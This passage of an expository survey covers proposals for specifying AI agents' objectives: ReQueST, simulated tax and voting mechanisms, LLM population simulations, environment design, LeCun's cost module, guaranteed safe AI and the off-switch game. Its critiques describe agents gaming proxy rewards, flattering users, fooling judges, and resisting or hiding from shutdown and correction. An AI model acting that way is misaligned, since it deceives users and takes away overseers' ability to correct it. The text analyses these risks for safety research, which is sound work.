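Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple navigation task. During training, the agent started near its goal and rarely went near a trap on the far side of the map. In the test, it started on the far side and had to get around the trap. Methods limited to feedback on real trajectories never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The researchers designed this task as a sanity check that ReQueST should pass, so the size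 of the difference means little. ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game, where the training and test conditions were the same.

The best value of $\lambda$ depended on the task. In the navigation task, ReQueST had to be allowed to generate positions that the agent could not have reached from its starting point. In the racing game, it worked best when every query followed the world model's predictions. A program with access to the true reward provided all the ratings, so these experiments couldn't show whether people would give useful ratings.

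Rahtz and colleagues later tried ReQueST with people, in the arena with the apples. One apple lay behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge, and in the other it had to avoid the two red blocks. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, producing about 10 million frames to train the world model. Rating took another 10 hours. A contractor watched a clip and drew a curve between −1 and 1 to show how good each moment was, instead of choosing labels. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the next 200 showed what the reward model rated very good or very bad.

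In the arena without walls, the resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for random movement. The standard reinforcement-learning agent ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes by the contractors. Removing the contractors' unsafe recordings didn't noticeably change the agent's safety, so the world model doesn't seem to have needed examples of actual falls. In the arena with the blocks, ReQueST was the only method that could do the task. People had rated touching the blocks as bad, and the reward based on their ratings, unlike the standard agent's reward, didn't depend on where the blocks were.

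The form of the ratings mattered a lot. When contractors used three labels instead of curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so there were few "good" moments to learn from. A curve gives information about every moment because it rises as the agent gets closer to an apple.

The curves rewarded being near an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to one and stay there. Rahtz and colleagues fixed this with a hand-written bonus of +100, which the agent received when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. The experiment shows that people can communicate an objective through ratings of imagined behavior, but the researchers chose that objective. They instructed the contractors to draw the curve according to the distance to the nearest visible apple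 and to mark the edge or the blocks as bad. In the 2019 version, too, the designers fix the reward for each category, so a person can say that a state is unsafe but not how many good outcomes would make up for it.

Errors in the world model affect ReQueST's ratings less than its planning. If the model wrongly predicts that an action will spill a glass, a person who rates the spill as bad has still given a correct answer about spills. But such errors can make the planner that uses the reward avoid a harmless action or choose a dangerous one. The images must still be clear enough for people to tell what is happening.

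Rahtz and colleagues point out that some tasks give little warning of danger. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly, so there may be few intermediate states for people to mark as bad. The method also assumes that people recognize unsafe states. People could easily spot an agent pushing red blocks, but a more capable system might tamper with its reward in ways that look harmless on video.

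## Simulations used to choose rules for societies and training worlds

With ReQueST, people judge the imagined behavior of one agent. Other researchers simulate whole societies to compare taxes and similar rules before anyone has to live under them. These simulations contain laws, such as how fast trees regrow or how much harder people work when wages rise, and institutional rules, such as tax rates. Evidence can show that a modeller got a law wrong, but a tax rate of 30% is an option, so it can't be wrong in that way. But someone has to choose which laws to build in, which institutional rules to compare, and how to measure which results are better. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) divides a policy simulation into similar parts, with outcome measures such as welfare, inequality and public trust.

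A simulator's laws are harder to write for people than for physical objects. Chu and colleagues distinguish physical, digital, social and scientific worlds, and in the social world the laws concern beliefs, goals and norms.

### A simulated economy with a learned tax

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, built a small economy on a grid. Four or ten simulated workers collect wood and stone, trade them, and use them to build houses. A house earns between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the worker's skill, and takes ten times as much effort as moving one square. Each worker is a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning to maximize its utility,

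$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - L,$$

where $C$ is the worker's coins, $L$ is the effort spent so far and $\eta$ is 0.23. Because of $\eta$, an extra coin adds about 0.59 to the utility of a worker who has 10 coins and 0.35 to that of one who has 100.

Another network, the planner, sets the tax rates. At the start of each of ten tax years, it picks a rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of 5 percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The researchers fixed the brackets and the equal split, so the planner can't change either.

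Training the workers and the planner together is unstable because every change in the tax changes which behavior benefits the workers. To avoid this, the workers learn first without taxes and then under nearly random ones, before the planner starts to optimize the tax. The workers learned strategies that nobody had programmed. Unskilled workers gathered materials and sold them to skilled ones, who built the houses, and high earners shifted income from one year to another to lower their tax.

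Zheng and colleagues trained planners on two measures of social welfare. The first multiplies productivity, the sum of all incomes, by equality. With $N$ workers, equality is

$$1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,G,$$

where $G$ is the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount. Multiplying this out gives a simpler description. The product equals $N$ times the average income of the poorer of two workers picked at random. It takes no account of effort, so a tax that got everyone to work harder for a little more money would score better. The second measure is a weighted sum of the workers' utilities, which do include effort. Each worker's weight is inversely proportional to income.

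The main comparison was with a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. With four workers, the learned tax scored over 12% higher on the product of equality and productivity and over 8% higher on the weighted sum. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. The learned tax also scored higher than no tax and, in nearly every setting, higher than a simplified US federal income tax.

In a simpler economy that met the assumptions behind Saez's formula, the planner arrived at almost the same rates as the formula, which suggests that the training works. The formula assumes that workers don't affect each other's incomes, but in the grid economy they do. When the tax rate rose for the most skilled builder's bracket, that builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the poorest workers earned less, although their own tax rates hadn't changed.

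With four workers, the learned schedule had its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets just below and above. Zheng and colleagues say that the environment is too complex for an intuitive explanation of such schedules. Without one, a government would have trouble defending the tax. The researchers also say that the results are not ready for real policy. The follow-up paper *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) likewise does not endorse using its learned policies.

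### How the measure of welfare picks the winner

The existing taxes ranked differently on the two measures. Saez's formula always scored higher than the federal schedule on the weighted sum of utilities, but the federal schedule often scored higher on the product of equality and productivity, especially with ten workers. It did so even though the researchers had retuned Saez's formula for each measure.

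An invented example with four workers shows how three schedules can each be the best:

| Schedule | Incomes after tax | Total income | Equality × total income | Poorest worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30, 140 | **200** | 67 | 10 |
| B | 25, 30, 35, 60 | 150 | **113** | 25 |
| C | 28, 28, 28, 36 | 120 | 112 | **28** |

A government that wants the highest total income should choose A. One that uses the measure from *The AI Economist* should choose B, and one that cares only about the poorest worker should choose C. All three could use the same simulator and agree on every number in the table.

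*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that the ranking of taxes in *The AI Economist* also depends on the simulated workers being limited to the actions the model allows. They can shift income between years, but they can't emigrate or work for cash.

### A rule trained on simulated players and put to a vote

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tried to avoid picking a welfare function by training a rule to win votes. In each of the ten rounds of their four-player game, every player receives coins and decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players. One "head" player gets 10 coins a round, and the other three get equal amounts, from 2 to 10 coins each.

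Suppose the head player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the others each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins, and three standard rules would divide it as follows:

| Rule | Head player | Each other player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian (equal shares) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian (in proportion to coins contributed) | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian (in proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

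Each rule has a weakness. Equal shares reward people who contribute nothing, and contributions fell over the rounds. The libertarian rule keeps the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, a head player who puts in 5 coins gets back half of them, and head players contributed little when the others were poor.

To search for a better rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate people who had played earlier versions of the game. These virtual players voted based on their payout divided by the coins they started with, because pilot studies had shown that people's votes depended most on this ratio. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most virtual votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest of the standard ones. Koster and colleagues tested this rule on new people and used the new data to improve the virtual players.

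The final rule pays people according to the share of their coins they contribute, but gives almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. Human players, who earned money from the game, tried this rule and a rival rule before voting between them. The final rule won 66.2% of votes against strict egalitarianism, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the two most unequal versions of the game, it got 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is statistically a tie. It also won 63.3% of votes against 61 human referees, who had trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for every vote they received.

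Koster and colleagues say this approach spares researchers from choosing an objective for each domain, but they still chose one, which was winning votes. A vote doesn't reflect how much the voter stands to gain or lose. If a new rule gave three players one more coin each and cost the fourth ten coins, it could win by three votes to one, while a planner that maximized total income would reject it. Players also seem to have voted largely out of self-interest. In a questionnaire, the best predictor of a player's vote was which referee the player expected to profit from personally, well ahead of which one seemed fairer.

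The way virtual players vote also affects which rule wins. One extra coin raises the relative payout of a player who starts with 2 coins five times as much as that of a player who starts with 10, so a rule can win poorer players' votes with fewer coins. Koster and colleagues recognize that majorities can mistreat minorities, and suggest that the objective could include protections, as laws often do. Someone would have to decide whom to protect and how strongly. People also choose the rival rules, and a rule that is more popular than three others may not be the one voters would like best.

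### Populations of language models

A virtual player that has learned one investment game can't react to a pension reform, but a language model can at least produce an answer. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) mentions a simulated society of more than 10,000 language-model agents used to study universal basic income. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeats the tax experiment with up to 100 workers run by Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta. Each worker has a short biography and a skill level drawn from American census data. In one version, workers who find the tax unsatisfactory lose a fixed amount of utility, set so that a mismatch of one tax bracket halves their utility. The researchers chose this penalty rather than measuring it in real taxpayers, and census data on incomes don't show how people would respond to a different tax.

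*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to simulate particular people. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for money. The researchers then gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) what each person had said and asked it to answer other questions as that person. The table shows how often the model picked the person's actual answer on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire.

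| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics were barely more useful than giving everyone the most common answer. The interviews helped a lot, and the combined version came fairly close to how consistent people were with themselves. But the richer descriptions brought no improvement in the economic games, where people made real choices about money. The simulated people behaved more like textbook profit-maximizers than the real ones did. Park and colleagues measured seven other distortions, including too little variety and exaggerated effects in experiments, and the combined version roughly halved them. For a tax planner, the lack of improvement in the games matters more than the good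 survey scores, because a planner most needs to predict how people behave with money at stake.

A tougher test gave less encouraging results. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, simulated people from their answers to over 500 questions, then put new questions to both the people and their simulated twins in 19 studies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations given only demographics and 0.629 for random answers. Across people, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real ones, compared with 0.15 for the demographic simulations. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer to a question is about as accurate as the average from ten real people. They found biases including stereotyping, ideological slant and excessive rationality, and the twins represented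 some groups better than others.

The lack of variety depends partly on how researchers ask the question. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a model played the same person 50 times, it gave the same answer every time for 57% of person-question pairs. Asking it once for the whole distribution of answers more than halved the gap between its answers and the human results. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in 84.3% of cases, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. However, the questions came from families of surveys that the first model had trained on.

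A simulation that gives realistic answers may still predict a policy's effects poorly. Suppose support for a carbon tax is 60% among people who saw no campaign and 64% among those who did. A simulation that gives 62% for both groups is only 2 points off for each but shows no effect from the campaign, while one that gives 50% and 54% is 10 points off for each but gets the 4-point effect right.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem in data from an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries, which tested 11 ways of influencing views and behavior on climate change. Three language models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, but their errors in estimating the experiment's effects were about twice as large (around 9 percentage points against 4.3). A prompt that made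 the individual answers more accurate made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. One reason is that the models' answers tied belief to action too closely, with a correlation of 0.39 for one model against 0.11 among real people. Li and Ji used small, older models, so newer ones may do better, but checking only that their answers look realistic wouldn't show whether they do.

The evidence on ranking is more encouraging. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's predictions for 70 experiments had an adjusted correlation of 0.91 with the real effects. As with the robot policies, a high correlation can help people choose which of ten leaflets to test, but it doesn't show whether any of them is worth using.

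### When people respond to the new rules

Even a model that predicts perfectly under existing rules may fail when the rules change, because a reform can change the habits and expectations that people formed under the old rules. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made this objection, now called the *Lucas critique*, to the economic models of his time.

For example, suppose a government has occasionally given households an unexpected one-off payment of 1,000 euros, and they have spent 300 of each payment and saved the rest. A model that has learned this pattern will predict that a permanent yearly payment of 1,000 raises spending by 300 a year. But households that expect the money every year have less reason to save it, and might spend 900. If $b(R)$ is how people behave under rule $R$ and $W$ is the resulting welfare, the government wants to know $W(R_{\text{new}}, b(R_{\text{new}}))$, but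 the model computes $W(R_{\text{new}}, b(R_{\text{old}}))$. This error would remain even if the government had chosen at random who received the old payments, so it is a different problem from confounding.

The problem is worst for large reforms. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026), which bases its advice on past surprises in policy, repeats a common defence of such methods, which is that if a change is modest enough, the public will take a long time to notice it, so its old behaviour remains a fair guide. That defence may apply to a small, brief deviation in interest rates, but it can't apply to a basic income.

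Economists often respond with *structural models*, which describe what people want and can do instead of what they have done, and compute their best behavior again under each new rule. The AI Economist does this by letting its simulated workers keep learning as the tax changes, so Zheng and colleagues claim that it avoids the Lucas critique. The claim holds for the simulated workers, but for real ones it also requires that the utility function, the disutility of effort and the list of possible actions be right. The researchers set these only roughly, so that the simulated incomes resembled the American distribution in 2018.

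Koster and colleagues tested what happens when such assumptions are wrong. They trained a second rule on simulated players that rationally maximized their own return rather than imitating people. When players had unequal numbers of coins, this rule paid mainly the three poorer players. In games with real people, the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57.2% of people voted for the rule trained on imitating players. When players had equal numbers of coins, the two rules did about equally well. But Lucas's objection applies to the imitating players, because they had to predict how people would react to rules nobody had yet played under. Repeating the cycle with new human data reduced that risk.

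Karten and colleagues say that letting their simulated workers vote planners in and out mitigates the Lucas critique, because the rules then evolve along with the economy. This doesn't seem to address the main difficulty, which is that the workers' reactions still come from a language model that learned about people from text written under existing rules.

A field trial puts the new rule into effect for some people, ideally chosen at random, and compares them with others. This measures real reactions instead of guessing them, but people may react differently to a rule they know is temporary. Someone who would quit a job if a basic income were permanent might stay in it during a two-year trial. A small trial also barely changes prices and wages, so it would miss effects like the one in the grid economy, where a tax on the rich lowered the price of wood. A simulation can include such effects,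 and a trial can test the simulation's assumptions about individuals, so there is good reason to use both.

### Choosing the next world to train in

Software can also choose the rules and layout of the worlds in which an agent practises. In *unsupervised environment design*, a program varies settings such as the position of walls in a maze, looking for the worlds from which the agent will learn most. Random mazes are often too easy, but a program that looked only for mazes where the agent fails would soon produce ones with no way out.

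The usual solution is to choose worlds by *regret*, which is how much better the agent could have done. Nobody knows the best possible result in a new maze, so *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) estimates it with a second agent. In this method, called PAIRED, the agent in training is the protagonist and the second agent is the antagonist. Both make several attempts in the same world, and

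$$\text{regret} \approx \max_{\tau^A} U(\tau^A) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\big[U(\tau^P)\big],$$

where $U$ is the total reward of an attempt, $\tau^A$ is an attempt by the antagonist and $\tau^P$ one by the protagonist. In an easy maze both might score 1, and in an impossible one both score 0, so the regret is zero either way. If the antagonist's best score is 0.9 and the protagonist averages 0.3, the regret is 0.6, and the program will favor mazes like that one. As the protagonist improves, the program has to find harder mazes that the antagonist can still solve.

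If this training reaches its ideal end point, the agent's largest regret in any world is as small as possible. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning can stall while the agent could still improve in some worlds. Suppose some mazes end in two identical doors, and the agent gets one try. It can only guess, so its regret stays at 0.5, half the possible reward, however long it practises. In other mazes its regret is 0.3 and could fall to zero, but the program keeps choosing the door mazes because their regret is larger. The paper proposes a stricter objective and an algorithm, ReMiDi, which kept learning in experiments where the standard method stagnated.

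Regret can't replace an objective, because its formula already includes one, $U$. Suppose a robot always takes the hospital's fast route, which has a 5% risk of knocking over a cart. If the reward counts only minutes, the robot's 2-minute trip is the best possible, so its regret is zero and gives no reason to train it in that corridor again. If a knocked-over cart counts as 100 minutes of delay, the same trip averages the equivalent of 7 minutes, against 4 for the safe route. The regret is then 3, and the corridor becomes a useful place to practise. Choosing worlds that a language model rates as interesting would avoid this formula, but would replace it with another objective.

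## Proposals for where an agent's objective should come from

In the simulated economies and training worlds, people chose the objective before any program searched for the best tax or the most useful maze. Researchers have also proposed more general approaches for agents far more capable than today's. An engineer could write the objective in advance, or the agent could derive it from measurements such as exam results or sales. Developers could prove that the agent stays within agreed limits, or build a system that predicts without pursuing goals. The agent could also stay uncertain about what people want and learn it from them. Some of the components exist, but the complete designs are still proposals.

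### A cost module written in advance

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* puts the objective in its own module. Slides by LeCun (2023) list this module alongside others that estimate the state of the world, predict future states, search for actions and store past costs. A *configurator* adjusts the other modules to the task.

The cost module has two parts, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes. The *intrinsic cost* measures immediate "discomfort", such as damage to the robot or the violation of a hard-coded rule, and training can't change it. The *critic* learns to predict future intrinsic cost. In a simple version, a planner that looks $T$ steps ahead would solve

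$$\min_{a_{1:T}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t) + V(s_T),$$

where $C$ is the intrinsic cost of a predicted state and $V$ is the critic's estimate of the costs after step $T$.

This design is attractive because safety rules, which LeCun calls guardrails, take effect during planning. If the world model predicts that a plan will break a rule, the plan gets a high cost before the robot moves. Training doesn't change $C$, so the agent can learn new facts while its basic drives stay the same. V-JEPA 2-AC tests the planning part of this design but has no such cost module.

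An engineer would have to write $C$. The 2022 paper suggests discomfort when the battery runs low or the robot gets too hot, and comfort when people praise it or seem joyful, but doesn't specify how to compute either. In the paper's design, the configurator can also modulate the intrinsic cost. In the hospital, it could lower the cost of a knocked-over cart from 100 minutes to 20 for an urgent delivery, and the robot would then take the fast route. Someone would still have to decide when such a change is right.

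Steven Byrnes, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that nobody knows what to put in the module that sets the agent's objective. An agent that dislikes a low battery has a reason to take control of its power supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. Removing such drives would not be enough, because curiosity may be essential for learning, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create similar incentives.

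For the social terms, Byrnes imagines people rating video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful or is praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and install it in the cost module. The robot could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin, since they would be close by, euphoric and grateful. The critic's estimates may also be wrong for plans unlike its training data, which gives the planner a second network to exploit. A better world model wouldn't fix either network and could help the planner find plans that exploit them.

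Byrnes admits that he is guessing at how LeCun would implement these terms. He also considers the reply that the paper is an early sketch and that all its modules are vague. He answers that someone planning to create a new intelligent species could not postpone the question of whether it will care about people. He accepts that a solution is possible in principle, since most people have social drives.

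LeCun is now working on prediction. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion in seed funding. In July 2026 he told an audience in Paris that large language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence. He is arguing for a different way of learning how the world works, and he could be right about that without settling what belongs in $C$.

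### Rewards from measured consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose basing more of an agent's objective on the many quantities it could use as a reward in the world, such as profit, exam results and energy consumption. A neural network would select and combine these to suit each user. If a user asked for help getting fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network.

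The proposal therefore has two levels of optimization. If $x_t$ stands for the measurements at step $t$ and $\phi$ for the settings of the reward network $r_\phi$, the agent learns the policy

$$\pi_\phi = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_\phi(x_t)\Big],$$

while the outer level adjusts $\phi$ so that users are more satisfied with what $\pi_\phi$ does. In the hospital, the measurements could be minutes and knocked-over carts. If the system started with $c = 10$, the robot would take the fast route and staff would complain about the carts. Once their complaints had pushed $c$ above 40, the robot would change its route on every later trip, so a little feedback could direct a great deal of practice.

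Measurements also have an advantage over human ratings because they record what happened, while a person who reads a plan can only guess whether it will work. An agent that learns from heart-rate data, for example, could discover good training plans that no expert would have approved. Silver and Sutton sketch this scheme as one possible approach.

Byrnes, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that an agent can raise these numbers in ways the user would hate. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise and prevent them from switching the agent off. The user would complain and the reward would change, and Byrnes agrees that correcting agents after they misbehave works well today and will keep working for a while. He expects it to fail once agents can plan around being corrected, for example by hiding what they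 are doing until people can no longer switch them off.

Byrnes adds that an agent may not pursue its reward even if the reward is right. It judges plans by a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong about plans it has never tried. He compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug even though they would find it rewarding. Some even take medicine that stops the drug from being rewarding. This is sensible for them, but a designer would have trouble predicting an agent that edited its own reward in the same way.

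In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that such failures will return in future systems because programmers write reward functions in code rather than natural language. This objection is less convincing against Silver and Sutton's proposal, because their reward network could be a language model that reads the user's request. But policies have already learned to fool vision-language judges. A user's satisfaction is also a proxy, and an agent could raise it by flattering the user or hiding side effects. The main disagreement is over whether agents will learn to evade correction before developers can reliably detect it. Byrnes supports his view with an argument rather than an experiment. Today's agents are easy to correct, but this is weak evidence against his view because he predicts it too.

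### Proofs that an agent stays within limits

People may be able to specify what must not happen even when they can't say exactly what they want. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs with three components. A *world model* describes how the agent's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* uses the world model to check that the agent meets the specification. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

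A specification differs from most rewards because an agent can satisfy it completely. A robot rewarded for speed can always try to save another second, but once it has met a limit on accidents, the limit gives it no reason to do anything more extreme. The agent's goal can also come from somewhere other than the specification.

Suppose the hospital's robot makes 50 trips per shift, and the hospital accepts at most a 5% chance per shift that the robot knocks over any medicines. If the model gives a risk of 0.1% per trip, independently of the other trips, the chance for the whole shift is $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or 4.9%, so the verifier can certify the robot. If the real risk per trip is 0.2%, the chance is 9.5%, and the robot exceeds the limit even though the proof contains no mistake. The proof also doesn't establish whether 5% was the right limit.

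Within the model, a proof can cover every possible situation, including those no one has tested. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of testing. They also compare today's AI to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

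How far a proof can be trusted depends on the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a policy proven to meet its specification in the model for $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if $\epsilon$ is one in a million, but about 37% if it is one in a thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues rank black-box learned simulators, such as video generators, near the bottom of their scale of world models, well below models that experts have fully audited or that rest on verified physics.

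People are especially hard to model. One option is to specify a set of things they might do and require the proof to hold for all of them. For example, suppose a delivery robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared. If people step out only from a doorway, and the robot always sees them at least 1.5 metres ahead, it can travel at 1.7 metres per second and still stop in time. If they might appear half a metre ahead, it can travel at only 1 metre per second. The second guarantee covers more behavior, but deliveries take longer.

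Finding proofs is difficult even for ordinary software, but checking them is much easier. A checker may need only a few hundred lines of code, so people could use a proof written by an AI they do not trust. This is a good reason to expect progress in AI to reduce the effort that verification takes.

Writing the specification may remain hard. If a chatbot must never give harmful advice, the world model has to predict what readers will do with the advice, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a strong optimizer can exploit an easily measured substitute for the real goal, and that data often fail to identify the reward people want. Narrow specifications are more practical, such as a requirement that a DNA synthesizer provably can't make certain pathogens. The researchers reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement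 of what to aim for, and that AI could help by finding cases where two proposed specifications disagree. People would still have to decide those cases. The researchers would ideally have society decide through collective deliberation which risks are acceptable, which would raise the same questions as choosing a measure of welfare for a tax.

They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But no person may be able to audit the AI's model, and they concede that a model of human behavior may have to give up either accuracy or interpretability. Their stronger reply is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit so that others can check them.

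### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding work on this approach. It originally planned to show that frontier AI could control physical systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that checks an AI's outputs against such guarantees.

The programme has changed a great deal since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the director, explained why he had cancelled a competition for a specialized machine-learning team. He expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won. His successor, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it she moves the £18 million intended for the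 team's work into tools for modelling and proof, and says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a total budget of £59 million. The agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

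Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a program's rules are already explicit and engineers can state many security requirements precisely. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But success with software wouldn't show that anyone can write an adequate specification for a hospital or an economy. Ammann's plan approaches writing such specifications partly as a social problem. It includes research on how the people affected could deliberate about acceptable risks and how to combine their preferences when they disagree.

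### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on the guaranteed-safe proposal, would rather not rely on agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. People could use the system to speed up research, study how to build more powerful AI safely, or check the actions of AI agents.

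To check an action, the system would estimate the probability of harm under each theory and average the results. If $D$ is the data, $\theta$ a theory and $a$ the proposed action, it would allow the action when

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, \theta) \;\le\; \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the highest risk that people are willing to accept. Suppose one theory has a probability of 90% and puts the risk of an injury at 0.1%, while another has a probability of 10% and puts it at 20%. The average is about 2.1%. A system that relied on the likelier theory alone would report 0.1% and could miss the danger.

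The main argument for this design is that a system trained only to explain data has no reward to tamper with and no goal that shutting it down would frustrate. Bengio and colleagues also argue that the training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power should make the system safer and more accurate. They discuss how goals might emerge anyway, and how a prediction can change what it predicts, as an election forecast might. To prevent this, the system could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. This is a research plan, and it is an open question whether a very capable predictor would stay free of goals.

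Even if it did, its users would still choose the questions, the definition of harm and the threshold. In the example above, a hospital with a 1% threshold would block the action, and one with a 5% threshold would allow it. The threshold must also account for how often the agent acts, because small risks add up, as they did over the robot's 50 trips.

A user could also turn the predictor into an agent by adding a short program that plans with its answers, as with any other world model. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the system could withhold answers that would influence the world in ways that violate ethical guidelines, but people have to write those guidelines. Defenders can reply that the design is meant to leave such decisions to people, and Bengio and colleagues write of allowing actions according to "our risk tolerances". On that reading, Scientist AI would provide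 much better information about consequences, and its users would choose the objective.

### Agents that are unsure what people want

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one objective, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to learn it from what the person does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple version to analyze when a robot would let someone switch it off.

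The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. A perfectly rational person stops the robot exactly when $U$ is negative. Waiting therefore yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so the robot never does worse by leaving the person able to switch it off.

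Suppose the hospital's robot could save 10 minutes by cutting through a ward at night. The shortcut is worth 10 if the staff don't mind and −20 if they do. If the robot estimates a 30% chance that they mind, acting at once is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$ on average. Waiting for a nurse who always decides correctly is worth $0.7 \times 10 = 7$, because the nurse blocks the shortcut whenever the staff would mind.

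If the nurse makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $7(1-e) - 6e$. The robot should still wait if $e$ is below 46%. The table shows how this limit changes as the robot becomes more confident that the staff don't mind.

| Robot's estimate of the chance that staff mind | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless nurse | Highest error rate at which waiting is no worse |
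|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain will therefore bypass any nurse who might make a mistake. This can be the right policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But bypassing the nurse is dangerous if the robot's confidence is misplaced. Suppose the robot estimates a 5% chance that the staff mind when the true chance is 30%, and the nurse errs 10% of the time. The robot will act at once and average 1, although waiting would have averaged 5.7.

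Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for the case where the robot's estimate of $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

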